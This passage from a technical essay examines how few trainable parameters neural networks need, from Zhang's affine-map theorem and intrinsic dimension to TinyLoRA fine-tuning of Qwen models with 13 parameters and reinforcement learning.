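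A finer grid requires fractions with more digits. Each digit takes a few layers of fixed width to decode, so a network with P weights can decode on the order of P digits. To use more trainable numbers, Zhang divides the list into S blocks, each with its own starting value and two fractions, which gives W = 3S + 1. The blocks share the frozen layers, so the model can store a number of values proportional to P · W. The map stays affine because the network looks up each block's numbers with a piecewise linear function whose coefficients are sums and differences of the trainable numbers.

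A ReLU network's output can't jump between neighbouring cells of the grid, so it is unreliable close to the boundaries. Zhang corrects this one coordinate at a time by taking the median of three slightly shifted copies of the network. At most one of the three is close to a boundary, so even if its value is far off, the median is not.

### Why no affine map does better

The lower bound uses the pseudo-dimension, which extends the VC dimension to real-valued outputs. The pseudo-dimension is the largest number of inputs for which we can choose thresholds, one per input, so that the model can place its outputs above or below these thresholds in every combination.

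The argument again counts sign patterns. While no neuron switches on or off, the outputs are polynomials in the weights, and substituting the affine map makes them polynomials in only W variables. A network with U hidden neurons has at most 2^U combinations of active and inactive neurons for each input. Warren's bound then limits the number of sign patterns to about 2^(UW), ignoring smaller factors. All 2^N sign patterns on N inputs can therefore occur only if N is at most of order U · W. Zhang's precise limit on the pseudo-dimension is 8P · min{W, P}.

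This limits the error, by the earlier argument with a grid of bumps. Here, the grid has h^(−n) bumps of width h, each with a height of order h^α. If a model approximates every combination of bumps with an error smaller than that height, the number of bumps is at most of order P · W. The error is therefore at least of order (P · W)^(−α/n).

### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem assumes exact real numbers. In the first row of the table, each trainable number has to hold about 2.5 billion bits. If each holds only b bits, the error is at least of order (W · b)^(−α/n), however large the frozen network is. For four 64-bit numbers and ten inputs, this bound is about 0.57, ignoring constants, compared with an error of at most 1 on this class for a model that always outputs zero. Some of the frozen weights also grow exponentially with the number of digits they help to decode.

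The affine map can contain P · W + P fixed numbers, which neither count includes. Zhang also designs the map specially, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that a random one would work. The theorem doesn't show that gradient descent could find the right trainable numbers, which depend discontinuously on the target, as in the earlier constructions that pack digits into weights.

### Scales, shifts and biases in a random network

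A network can learn to classify images even when most of its parameters are frozen at random values. Many networks contain normalisation layers, which standardise each neuron's input, multiply it by a trainable scale and add a trainable shift. Frankle, Schwab and Morcos (2020), in *Training BatchNorm and Only BatchNorm*, froze all the other weights of deep image classifiers at random values and trained only the scales and shifts. Accuracy reached 82% on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%. On ImageNet, the right category was among the network's top five 32% of the time, compared with 0.5% for guessing. Training the same number of randomly chosen weights elsewhere in the network gave much lower accuracy. Training the scales and shifts switched off about a third of the random features.

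Giannou, Rajput and Papailiopoulos (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Tuning Only the Normalization Layers*, prove that scales and shifts can turn a random ReLU network into an exact copy of any smaller one on bounded inputs. To copy a layer of width k, they use two random layers with k² neurons between them. If shifts keep these neurons switched on, the two layers multiply their input by

γ₁A₁ + γ₂A₂ + … ,

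where the γs are the k² scales and each A is a fixed k × k matrix of rank one. A k × k matrix has k² entries, and with probability one the k² random matrices are linearly independent, so some choice of scales produces any matrix we want.

For k = 100, the layer to be copied has 10,000 weights. The random layers have two million frozen weights and 20,200 trainable scales and shifts. The method therefore doesn't reduce the number of trainable parameters. By the covering argument, it couldn't, because with fewer than k² scales the random layers would fail to copy almost every k × k matrix. If the matrix has rank r, however, copying it as a product of two factors needs only about k · r neurons between the random layers.

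A network can also fit many curves when only its biases are trained. Suppose it has one input and one hidden layer of ReLUs, with every weight frozen at a random value. Changing a neuron's bias moves the bend in its graph left or right but doesn't alter how much the slope changes there. A very negative bias switches the neuron off throughout a bounded interval. With enough random neurons, we can switch off the ones we don't need and position the bends of the others so that their combined slope changes roughly reproduce a given curve. This needs a much wider hidden layer than a fully trained network would.

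Training only the biases, or only the scales and shifts, uses an affine map of the kind Zhang's theorem covers, so the theorem's lower bound applies in both cases.

### Random lines and planes

A random affine map can also change all the weights at once. We freeze a randomly oriented set of W directions and a starting point in P-dimensional parameter space, then train only how far to move in each direction. Training therefore searches a flat W-dimensional slice through the starting point, so it can succeed only if the slice passes through a region of low loss.

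As a three-dimensional example, suppose the low-loss region is a ball whose radius is a tenth of the distance from its center to the starting point. A random line through the starting point has a 0.5% chance of hitting the ball, and a random plane through that point has a 10% chance. If the region is instead an infinite plane, a random line meets it with probability one, because only lines parallel to the plane miss it. If the region is an infinite line, a random line almost surely misses it, but a random plane almost surely meets it.

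In P dimensions, a random slice of dimension W almost surely meets a flat region of dimension s if W + s is at least P, and almost surely misses it otherwise. So W must be at least P − s, the number of directions in which the region is constrained.

*Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (Li, Farkhoor and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with 1,000 parameters in ten groups of 100. The first group must sum to 1, the second to 2, and so on up to 10. These ten equations leave a flat 990-dimensional set of solutions. On a random W-dimensional slice, the equations have only W unknowns, and they have a solution once W reaches 10. In the experiment, training first succeeded at W = 10.

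### Intrinsic dimension

We usually can't count the constraints directly in real networks. Li and colleagues instead increased W until training in a random slice reached 90% of the performance of ordinary training, and called that value of W the intrinsic dimension. Some of the networks were convolutional, meaning they apply the same small filters across the whole image.

| Task | Network | Total parameters | Intrinsic dimension |
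|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | Fully connected | 199,210 | 750 |
| MNIST digits | Convolutional | 44,426 | 290 |
| MNIST, random labels | Fully connected | 959,610 | 190,000 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | Fully connected | 656,810 | 9,000 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | Convolutional | 62,006 | 2,900 |
| ImageNet photographs | Convolutional | 1,248,424 | over 500,000 |
| Balancing a pole | Fully connected | 562 | 4 |
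| Atari Pong | Convolutional | 1,005,974 | 6,000 |

The intrinsic dimension hardly depended on the size of the network. Across 20 fully connected networks trained on MNIST, the number of parameters P varied by a factor of 24, while the intrinsic dimension varied by a factor of 1.33, and some of that variation was probably noise. Nearly every added weight therefore added a dimension to the set of solutions rather than a constraint on it.

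The frozen parameters affect how many trainable ones are needed. Li and colleagues also trained 1,000 small fully connected networks in the ordinary way. For most levels of accuracy, even the smallest network to reach that level had more trainable parameters than a random slice of a larger network needed. When they scrambled the pixels of every digit in the same way, the fully connected network's intrinsic dimension stayed at 750, but the convolutional network's rose from 290 to 1,400 because its filters rely on neighbouring pixels being related.

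The 750 numbers are enough only because real digits follow patterns. Memorising random labels for 50,000 digits with 90% accuracy takes at least 127,000 bits, and 750 numbers of 32 bits hold only 24,000. In the experiment, memorising the random labels took 190,000 numbers, or about 0.7 bits per number, which is similar to the 0.785 bits per parameter that Song and Ye measured for random labels.

The 90% criterion is also lenient. Li and colleagues found that matching a well-tuned network completely could take nearly as many trainable numbers as the network has weights. By contrast, *Visualizing the loss landscapes of physics-informed neural networks* (2026) reports an example in which a network solving a differential equation reached the full network's loss when trained along only ten random directions, though training took longer.

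### The view from the starting point

Low-loss regions are neither flat nor infinite, so the rule about dimensions doesn't apply to them directly. In *How many degrees of freedom do we need to train deep networks*, Larsen, Fort and colleagues (2021) replace the dimension of the region with a measure of how large it looks from the starting point. They project the region onto a sphere of radius 1 around that point, as the moon appears as a disc on the night sky.

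The measure is the square of the Gaussian width. To find the Gaussian width of a set, draw a random vector with independent normal coordinates, measure how far the set extends along it, average over many such vectors and take half. A ball of radius 1 in k dimensions has a width of about √k, so the square is about k, and it behaves like a dimension. By a theorem that Yehoram Gordon proved in 1988, a random slice very probably misses the region if W is clearly below

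P − (Gaussian width)².

Above this threshold, the slice very probably hits the region if the region is convex, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its points. For other shapes, the theory guarantees only that the slice hits the smallest convex region containing the original one.

If the low-loss region is a ball whose radius is a tenth of its distance from the start, its squared width is about P/100, and a network with a million weights would need about 990,000 trainable numbers. The MNIST network with 199,210 weights needs only 750, so the squared width of its low-loss region must be at least about 198,460. That region must therefore be very wide in almost every direction, which is consistent with the earlier finding that exact fits form a surface of dimension P − N.

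Larsen and colleagues trained three kinds of image classifier in random slices of increasing dimension. The fraction of runs that reached a target loss rose sharply from 0 to 1 around a threshold dimension, which was higher for stricter targets. The threshold was lower when they first trained all the weights for a few steps and then chose a random slice through the result. This training moved the starting point closer to the region of weights that meet the target, and a random slice is more likely to hit that region from nearby.

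The count of trainable numbers leaves out those first steps, which adapt all P weights to the target. Another of their methods reached full accuracy with only 20 to 60 trainable numbers, but it took the directions of the slice from a complete training run, so those directions already contained information about the solution. Similarly, Jin and Yuan's elephant has few parameters because they chose its four waves by looking at the drawing.

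### Predicting the threshold

The Gaussian width of a low-loss region is very hard to calculate. Cheng, Eslamian and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting When Random Low-Dimensional Reparameterizations Train Neural Networks*, estimate the threshold from the curvature of the loss near a solution. They approximate the loss as a bowl with curvature λᵢ in direction i, and write Δᵢ for the distance from the start to the solution in that direction. For a given W, they find the number κ for which

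W = Σ λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ).

The best point on a random slice then has an expected excess loss of about

½ Σ κλᵢΔᵢ²/(λᵢ + κ).

A direction much steeper than κ adds almost 1 to the first sum, and a much flatter one adds almost nothing. A larger W makes κ smaller, which reduces the remaining loss.

Suppose 128 directions have curvature 1 and the rest are flat. The first equation gives W = 128/(1 + κ), and the share of the excess loss that remains is κ/(1 + κ), or 1 − W/128. Removing 90% of the excess loss should therefore take 115.2 trainable numbers. In simulations with 4,096 parameters, half of the random slices succeeded at about 114.8 trainable numbers, and this figure stayed close to 114 as P rose from 1,024 to 16,384.

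The threshold depends on the direction of the solution as well as its distance. When Cheng and colleagues changed only the direction, the threshold varied by up to a factor of 37. An earlier formula by Larsen and colleagues used only the distance, so it can't account for this variation. With curvatures measured in trained networks, the new formula predicted the threshold of the bowl-shaped approximation to within 1% in all six cases.

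Predicting what happens in training is harder. For a small convolutional network, the bowl-shaped approximation gave a threshold of 431 trainable numbers, but actual training, which had its own criterion for success, required 3,072 or 6,144, depending on the type of random map. Plain gradient descent with momentum needed 1.6 to 2 times as many as AdamW, a method that adapts its step sizes. The formula also requires an estimate of where the solution lies, which usually means partly training the network first.

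### Training from scratch and fine-tuning

Cheng and colleagues then measured the threshold directly for several networks. They counted a run as successful if its training loss came within 0.05 of a fully trained version's loss, and defined the threshold as the W at which half the runs succeeded.

| Network and task | Start | Weights the map can change | Threshold W | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
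| Small fully connected network, MNIST | Random | 6,634 | 939–1,195 | 14–18% |
| Small convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | Random | 19,466 | 3,072–6,144 | 16–32% |
| ViT-Tiny, CIFAR-10 | Random | 1,806,538 | about 380–600 | 0.02–0.03% |
| ViT-Tiny, CIFAR-100 | Random | 1,823,908 | about 3,100–3,300 | 0.17–0.18% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Random | 11,173,962 | about 6,000 | 0.05% |
| bert-tiny, film reviews | Pretrained | 413,314 | 1,792–2,560 | 0.43–0.62% |

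Bert-tiny is a small language model already trained on a large amount of text. Its task was to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The threshold was 0.43% to 0.62% of its adjustable weights, compared with 14% to 32% for the two small networks that started from random weights.

Pretraining may not explain the whole difference, because, as Cheng and colleagues warn, this isn't a controlled comparison. The models, tasks and loss targets all differ, and the share for bert-tiny leaves out nearly four million embedding weights that stayed frozen. ViT-Tiny, a small transformer for images, started from random weights and needed an even smaller share than bert-tiny. Bert-tiny needed more trainable numbers than the small MNIST network, and its share is smaller largely because its P is much larger.

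The thresholds also depend on how good the fully trained network is. The ViT-Tiny used for comparison was only 36% accurate on CIFAR-10 and 14% on CIFAR-100, so its training loss was easy to match. When Cheng and colleagues trained the comparison ResNet-18 better, no value of W from the original experiment was enough to match its loss. In a separate test with more training data, a random slice with 1,048,576 trainable numbers, equal to 9.4% of the number of weights, classified 90.3% of new images correctly, about the same as full training (90.0%).

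A fairer test of pretraining would use the same network and task from both starting points. W would also be easier to count than for a start already partly trained on the target, because pretraining fixes the frozen weights before anyone chooses the task, and the same weights can serve many tasks. Only the numbers trained afterwards therefore count towards W.

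## Fine-tuning language models with a handful of parameters

Fine-tuning, which means training a pretrained language model further for a particular task, sometimes needs very few trainable parameters. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, reported that 13 trainable numbers raised a model's accuracy on school maths problems from 76% to 91%. (John Morris also led the earlier measurement of capacity with random strings.)

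### From LoRA to TinyLoRA

Let M be one of the model's weight matrices, with p rows and q columns. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Edward Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021, freezes M and adds a correction:

M + BA,

where B is a p × r matrix, A is an r × q matrix, and training changes only A and B. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and rank r = 1, this takes 8,192 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million.

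The possible corrections in this example form a set of dimension 8,191, by the formula for low-rank matrices. Training usually starts from B = 0, where changing A has no effect on the product. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) calculate in *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* that the first step therefore misses r(q − r) of these dimensions. In this example, that step can move M in only 4,096 independent directions, and the other 4,095 become available once B is no longer zero.

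LoRA-XS, published by Klaudia Bałazy and colleagues in 2024, needs far fewer numbers. It uses the singular value decomposition, which writes M as a sum of rank-one matrices ordered from strongest to weakest. The r strongest add up to a product UΣVᵀ, and LoRA-XS inserts a small trainable r × r matrix R into this product:

M + UΣRVᵀ.

This takes r² numbers per weight matrix, however large the matrix is. With r = 1, R is a single number that strengthens or weakens the strongest component of M.

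Even then, a model needs one number for each weight matrix. Qwen2.5-7B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 28 layers with seven such matrices each, or 196 in total. TinyLoRA, the method that Morris and colleagues propose, builds R from fixed random matrices,

R = v₁P₁ + … + vᵤPᵤ,

and trains only the u numbers v₁ to vᵤ. Several weight matrices can share the same numbers, so the total can be as low as one. The total of 13 is what we get if each number serves up to 16 of the 196 matrices.

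| Method | Trainable numbers per p × q matrix | Smallest total for Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | pq | 7.6 billion |
| LoRA | r(p + q) | about 2.5 million |
| LoRA-XS | r² | 196 |
| TinyLoRA | u, which matrices can share | 1 |

Morris and colleagues got the best results with r = 2, where the corrections only rescale and mix the two strongest components of each weight matrix. LoRA-XS and TinyLoRA search a flat slice through the pretrained weights, as in the intrinsic dimension experiments, but here the slice's directions depend on those weights.

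### The 13-parameter experiment

Morris and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which can already follow instructions, on 7,500 math word problems from GSM8K. They compared supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to predict worked solutions token by token, with reinforcement learning, in which it writes its own solutions and receives a reward of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 otherwise. Their reinforcement learning algorithm, GRPO, generates several solutions to each problem and makes those with above-average rewards more likely.

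With 13 trained numbers of 16 bits each (26 bytes), reinforcement learning raised accuracy from 76% to 91%, and supervised fine-tuning raised it to 83%. With 120 numbers, the results were 95% and 84%. Even a single number gave a gain of 4 points under reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning worked best with at least a million trainable numbers. For each size, the researchers tried seven learning rates and kept the one with the best average over three runs. (The paper's abstract gives the model's size as 8 billion parameters, but its tables list 7.6 billion.)

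The gain looks much smaller in the paper's second set of experiments. The same model starts at 88.2% on GSM8K and reaches 91.8% after training 13 parameters, compared with 91.7% for full fine-tuning. These experiments used a different prompt format and trained on 8,523 harder problems from the MATH dataset. The starting accuracies and full fine-tuning results came from an earlier paper by Weihao Zeng and colleagues. The model's accuracy before training is 12 points higher here than in the first set, which suggests that much of the original gain depended on how the model was prompted and graded.

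On harder tests, the starting accuracy was lower and the gains were larger. The table shows the average accuracy, in percent, over GSM8K and five harder problem sets, including problems from the American competitions AMC and AIME.

| Model | Untrained | 13 or 16 numbers | 196 or 252 | 392 or 504 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 32.7 | 37.1 | 45.0 | 46.1 | 48.0 |
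| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 40.3 | 50.1 | 53.2 | 54.4 | 55.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Math | 37.2 | not tested | 43.7 | 52.8 | 59.5 |

For the 7B Instruct model, training 13 parameters gave about two thirds of the gain from full fine-tuning, and training 196 gave 87%. With 13 parameters, accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 3.3% to 16.0%, but that test has only 30 problems.

Larger models needed fewer trainable parameters to reach 95% of the performance of full fine-tuning. Morris and colleagues expect that models with trillions of parameters may need to train only a handful for many tasks. Meta's Llama models needed about ten times as many trainable parameters as Qwen models for the same performance, and barely improved with fewer than five. With 100 trained parameters, the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen reached 74% on GSM8K and that of Llama reached 60%. Qwen may have done better because its pretraining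 text contained similar problems. The newsletter Kaitchup's *LoRA but with Only 13 Parameters??* calls the experiments "interesting but incomplete" and describes them as another case of reinforcement learning reliably improving Qwen at maths.

### Searching without gradients

With so few trainable numbers, we can search for good values directly. In *How Low Can You Go*, Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026) replaced gradients with Bayesian optimisation, a method for problems in which each trial takes a lot of time or computation and gives a noisy result. They set the trainable numbers to some values, tested the language model on 256 problems, and recorded how many it solved. They then used a statistical model to estimate the accuracy for other values and the uncertainty of each estimate, and chose the next values to try based on both.

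The study compared this search with GRPO in 2,098 training runs on ten models. With one, two and four trainable numbers, the search beat GRPO by an average of 0.6, 1.4 and 0.9 points on GSM8K across four base models (models without instruction training). It used about 30% as much computation as GRPO. Its lead faded at eight numbers, and with 64 or 256 it usually did worse.

These experiments also test TinyLoRA independently, with uneven results. On MATH-500, a set of 500 harder problems, training four numbers improved the base version of Qwen2.5-7B by 6.9 points with GRPO and by 10.3 with the search. Training up to four numbers with GRPO improved Llama 3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B by at most 1.9 points. Neither method produced a gain distinguishable from noise on the Instruct models. Even LoRA, with millions of trainable numbers, improved Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by only 2.9 points on MATH-500.

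That is a weaker result than Morris and colleagues found for the same Instruct model, but the studies aren't directly comparable because Kulkarni and colleagues limited solutions to 1,024 tokens, while Morris and colleagues allowed about 3,000 to 4,000. If the trained parameters help mainly by making the model write longer solutions, the shorter limit would hide some of the benefit.

The size of the gain also depends on how the model chooses each token. It can draw tokens at random according to their probabilities, or always take the most likely one, which is called greedy decoding. Before fine-tuning, the base version of Qwen2.5-7B solved 64.9% of the GSM8K problems with random draws and 88.0% with greedy decoding. GRPO with 64 trained numbers raised the first figure by 15.8 points and the second by only 1.0. Most of the improvement therefore came from making the model more likely to give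 the answers it already produced with greedy decoding.

### How much information training supplies

Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning give a model very different amounts of information. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) explains this using a single training step in reinforcement learning, which is a direction multiplied by a number. The direction depends on the solution the model wrote, and only the number depends on the reward. If the reward records only whether an answer was right, each solution therefore supplies at most about one bit about the task.

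In one of the lab's experiments, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters wrote 32 solutions to each of about 10,000 problems. Training on these could supply at most 320,000 bits of information, one per solution. A rank-1 LoRA correction for this model has about 3 million trainable numbers, which is more than enough to store that information, and it learned as well as full fine-tuning. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide for users of its training software, explains how to reproduce these results.

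A worked solution supplies much more information. Memorising text takes roughly one bit per token, so memorising a data set of 10 million tokens takes about 10 million bits. When the lab used supervised fine-tuning on large data sets, low-rank corrections kept up with full fine-tuning at first and then fell behind. Lower-rank corrections fell behind sooner, as we would expect if they were running out of capacity.

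The same reasoning doesn't fully explain the 13-parameter result. On GSM8K, Morris and colleagues generated four solutions to each of 7,500 problems and went through the problems three times. The rewards could therefore supply up to 90,000 bits, but thirteen 16-bit numbers can hold only 208 bits. The limit on what rewards supply explains why a few million trainable numbers are enough, but 13 can be enough only if the change the model needs has a very short description.

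Morris and colleagues suggest that supervised fine-tuning does worse with few parameters because it doesn't show the model which details of a worked solution matter, so the model has to use capacity on the wording as well as the method. However, the amount of information in the training signal may not be the main problem. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, first trained a teacher model by reinforcement learning. A student with a TinyLoRA correction then wrote its own solutions, and the teacher guided it on every token. On maths problems, this gave about 10% higher training rewards than applying reinforcement learning to the student directly. A tiny correction can therefore benefit from detailed guidance, at least when it is given on text the model itself wrote.

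The short description has another advantage, which is that it limits overfitting. Consider one setting of the 13 numbers, fixed before we draw N problems at random. By a standard inequality, the chance that its accuracy on these problems exceeds its true accuracy by more than t is at most e^(−2Nt²). There are at most 2²⁰⁸ settings, so the chance that this happens for any of them is at most

2²⁰⁸ · e^(−2Nt²).

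For N = 7,500 and t = 0.1, this is less than 0.3%. The trained model's accuracy on new problems of the same kind is therefore almost certainly no more than 10 percentage points below its accuracy on the training problems. The argument assumes that the frozen weights don't depend on the training problems, which is false if the pretraining text contained those problems.

Zhu and colleagues prove a more general version that allows the model's answers to be sampled randomly. They applied it to maths, programming, general-knowledge reasoning and writing database queries. Their compressed student models kept 84% to 97% of the performance of ordinary LoRA, and the guaranteed accuracies exceeded those of the untrained models by 9% to 51%. Tiny corrections are useful beyond maths, although these tasks don't show that they can store new facts.

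### Planted secrets

Tan and colleagues tested the storage of new facts more directly. They trained a small Qwen model on random codes, along with questions whose answers it could read from the prompt. The codes appeared only as answers, so the model had to store them to answer correctly. The LoRA correction had 2.2 million trainable numbers, far more than it needed to hold all the codes.

Supervised fine-tuning stored 92% of the information in the two-digit codes and 60% in the eight-digit ones. GRPO stored none in either case. During GRPO training, the model wrote 1,536 answers for each two-digit code that appeared 64 times in the training data, and at most ten matched. It never produced an eight-digit code. An answer that the model never writes can't earn a reward, so reinforcement learning can't make it more likely.

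GRPO can store answers that the model often produces. On three-digit addition, it stored about 57 bits specific to its 2,000 training examples, compared with 193 for supervised fine-tuning at about the same accuracy.

Pretraining doesn't seem to help a correction store more arbitrary data. In another experiment, Tan and colleagues attached the same LoRA correction to a pretrained network and to one with random weights, and trained the correction in each case to memorise random strings. When training could also adjust the overall scale of the outputs, the correction stored 2.96 bits per trainable parameter on the pretrained network and 3.23 on the random one. The benefit of pretraining must therefore come from what the frozen weights already contain.

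### Good solutions near the pretrained weights

Small random changes to a pretrained model's weights often improve it at a particular task. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, added random noise to all the weights of Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters and measured what share of these changes improved accuracy by a given amount. That share rose steadily with model size. Most changes that helped with one task made the model worse at others.

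This suggests a simple training method: generating thousands of random changes, testing each one on some training problems, keeping the best 50, and having the 50 resulting models vote on each answer. For most of the models and tasks in the study, this did about as well as GRPO and other standard methods, or better, with the same training computation. It failed on the smallest models and on models without pretraining. Keeping only the best change worked much worse than voting.

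Choosing one change from a fixed list of 5,000 takes about 12 bits, and choosing 50 of them takes about 400. More generally, if one in a thousand random changes improves the model enough, specifying one that does takes about 10 bits. Good solutions are abundant near the pretrained weights, which could explain why fine-tuning needs so few trainable numbers, and why larger models need fewer.

Gan and Isola reproduced the effect in a small network that predicts the next value of a curve. After pretraining on several kinds of curve, random changes to its weights produced many different continuations, some of which fitted a new straight line well. Without pretraining, small changes had almost no useful effect. After pretraining only on straight lines, the network already predicted them almost perfectly, so there was little left to improve.

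### Selecting behaviour or learning a skill

The 13 trained numbers hold 208 bits, enough to store only about 20 three-digit answers or the facts about four of Allen-Zhu and Li's invented people. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already has the knowledge to solve the problems, and that training changes only its style, for example by making it write longer solutions.

Gan and Isola measured how much of the improvement came from the format of the answers. GSM8K's strict grading rejects a correct number if it doesn't follow the right marker. With their voting method, a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters reached 86.7% accuracy. On 19.0% of the test problems, the original model found the right number but wrote it in the wrong format. On another 12.3%, the original model's number was wrong and the voting method's answer was right. This second group is evidence of better reasoning,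 but some of the improvement may come from the voting, which also helps models trained in other ways.

Another experiment suggests that fine-tuning selects abilities the model already has. David, Caillon and Allauzen (2026), in *The Behavioral Rate of Fine-Tuning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on maths questions with correct final answers but explanations taken from other questions. This reduced its accuracy on GSM8K from 77.6% to 23.7%. When they compressed the resulting LoRA correction very coarsely, accuracy rose to 82.9%, above that of the original model. The model could hardly have learned better reasoning from explanations that didn't match the questions. Much of the effect came from reducing the correction's magnitude, which suggests that a small step in the trained direction helped and the full step went too far.

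The same paper shows that some effects of fine-tuning need far more than 208 bits. It defines the behavioural rate as the smallest compressed size, in bits per number, of a correction that keeps 90% of the improvement in predicting new text from the task. For maths solutions on Qwen2.5-7B, this rate was 0.41. A rank-16 correction for a model of this size has about 40 million numbers, which gives a total of about 16 million bits. Better compression might reduce this total, but predicting the full text of a solution is also much harder than getting the final answer right.

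The behavioural rate depended on the frozen model as well as the data. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which had extra pretraining on maths, needed 1.03 bits per number for the same maths data. So extra pretraining on relevant data doesn't always reduce the bits needed to store the improvement.

Researchers also disagree about whether reinforcement learning creates new skills when it can change many more parameters. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) reviews both positions. Several studies find that the trained model is more accurate on a single attempt but often solves fewer problems than the original model when both have many attempts, which suggests that training concentrates on solutions the model could already find. Some recent studies argue instead that reinforcement learning can combine simple skills into complex ones that the original model lacked, and test this on artificial tasks that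 separate the simple skills from their combinations.

The 208-bit limit doesn't settle this question, because a short instruction can have a large effect. If the frozen weights already contain two procedures, a single number might be enough to make the model use one after the other. A stricter test would give the original model hundreds of attempts at each problem and check whether the model with 13 trained numbers solves any that the original never does. Morris and colleagues compared average accuracies instead, and no published experiment appears to have shown a new skill of this kind with so few trained numbers.
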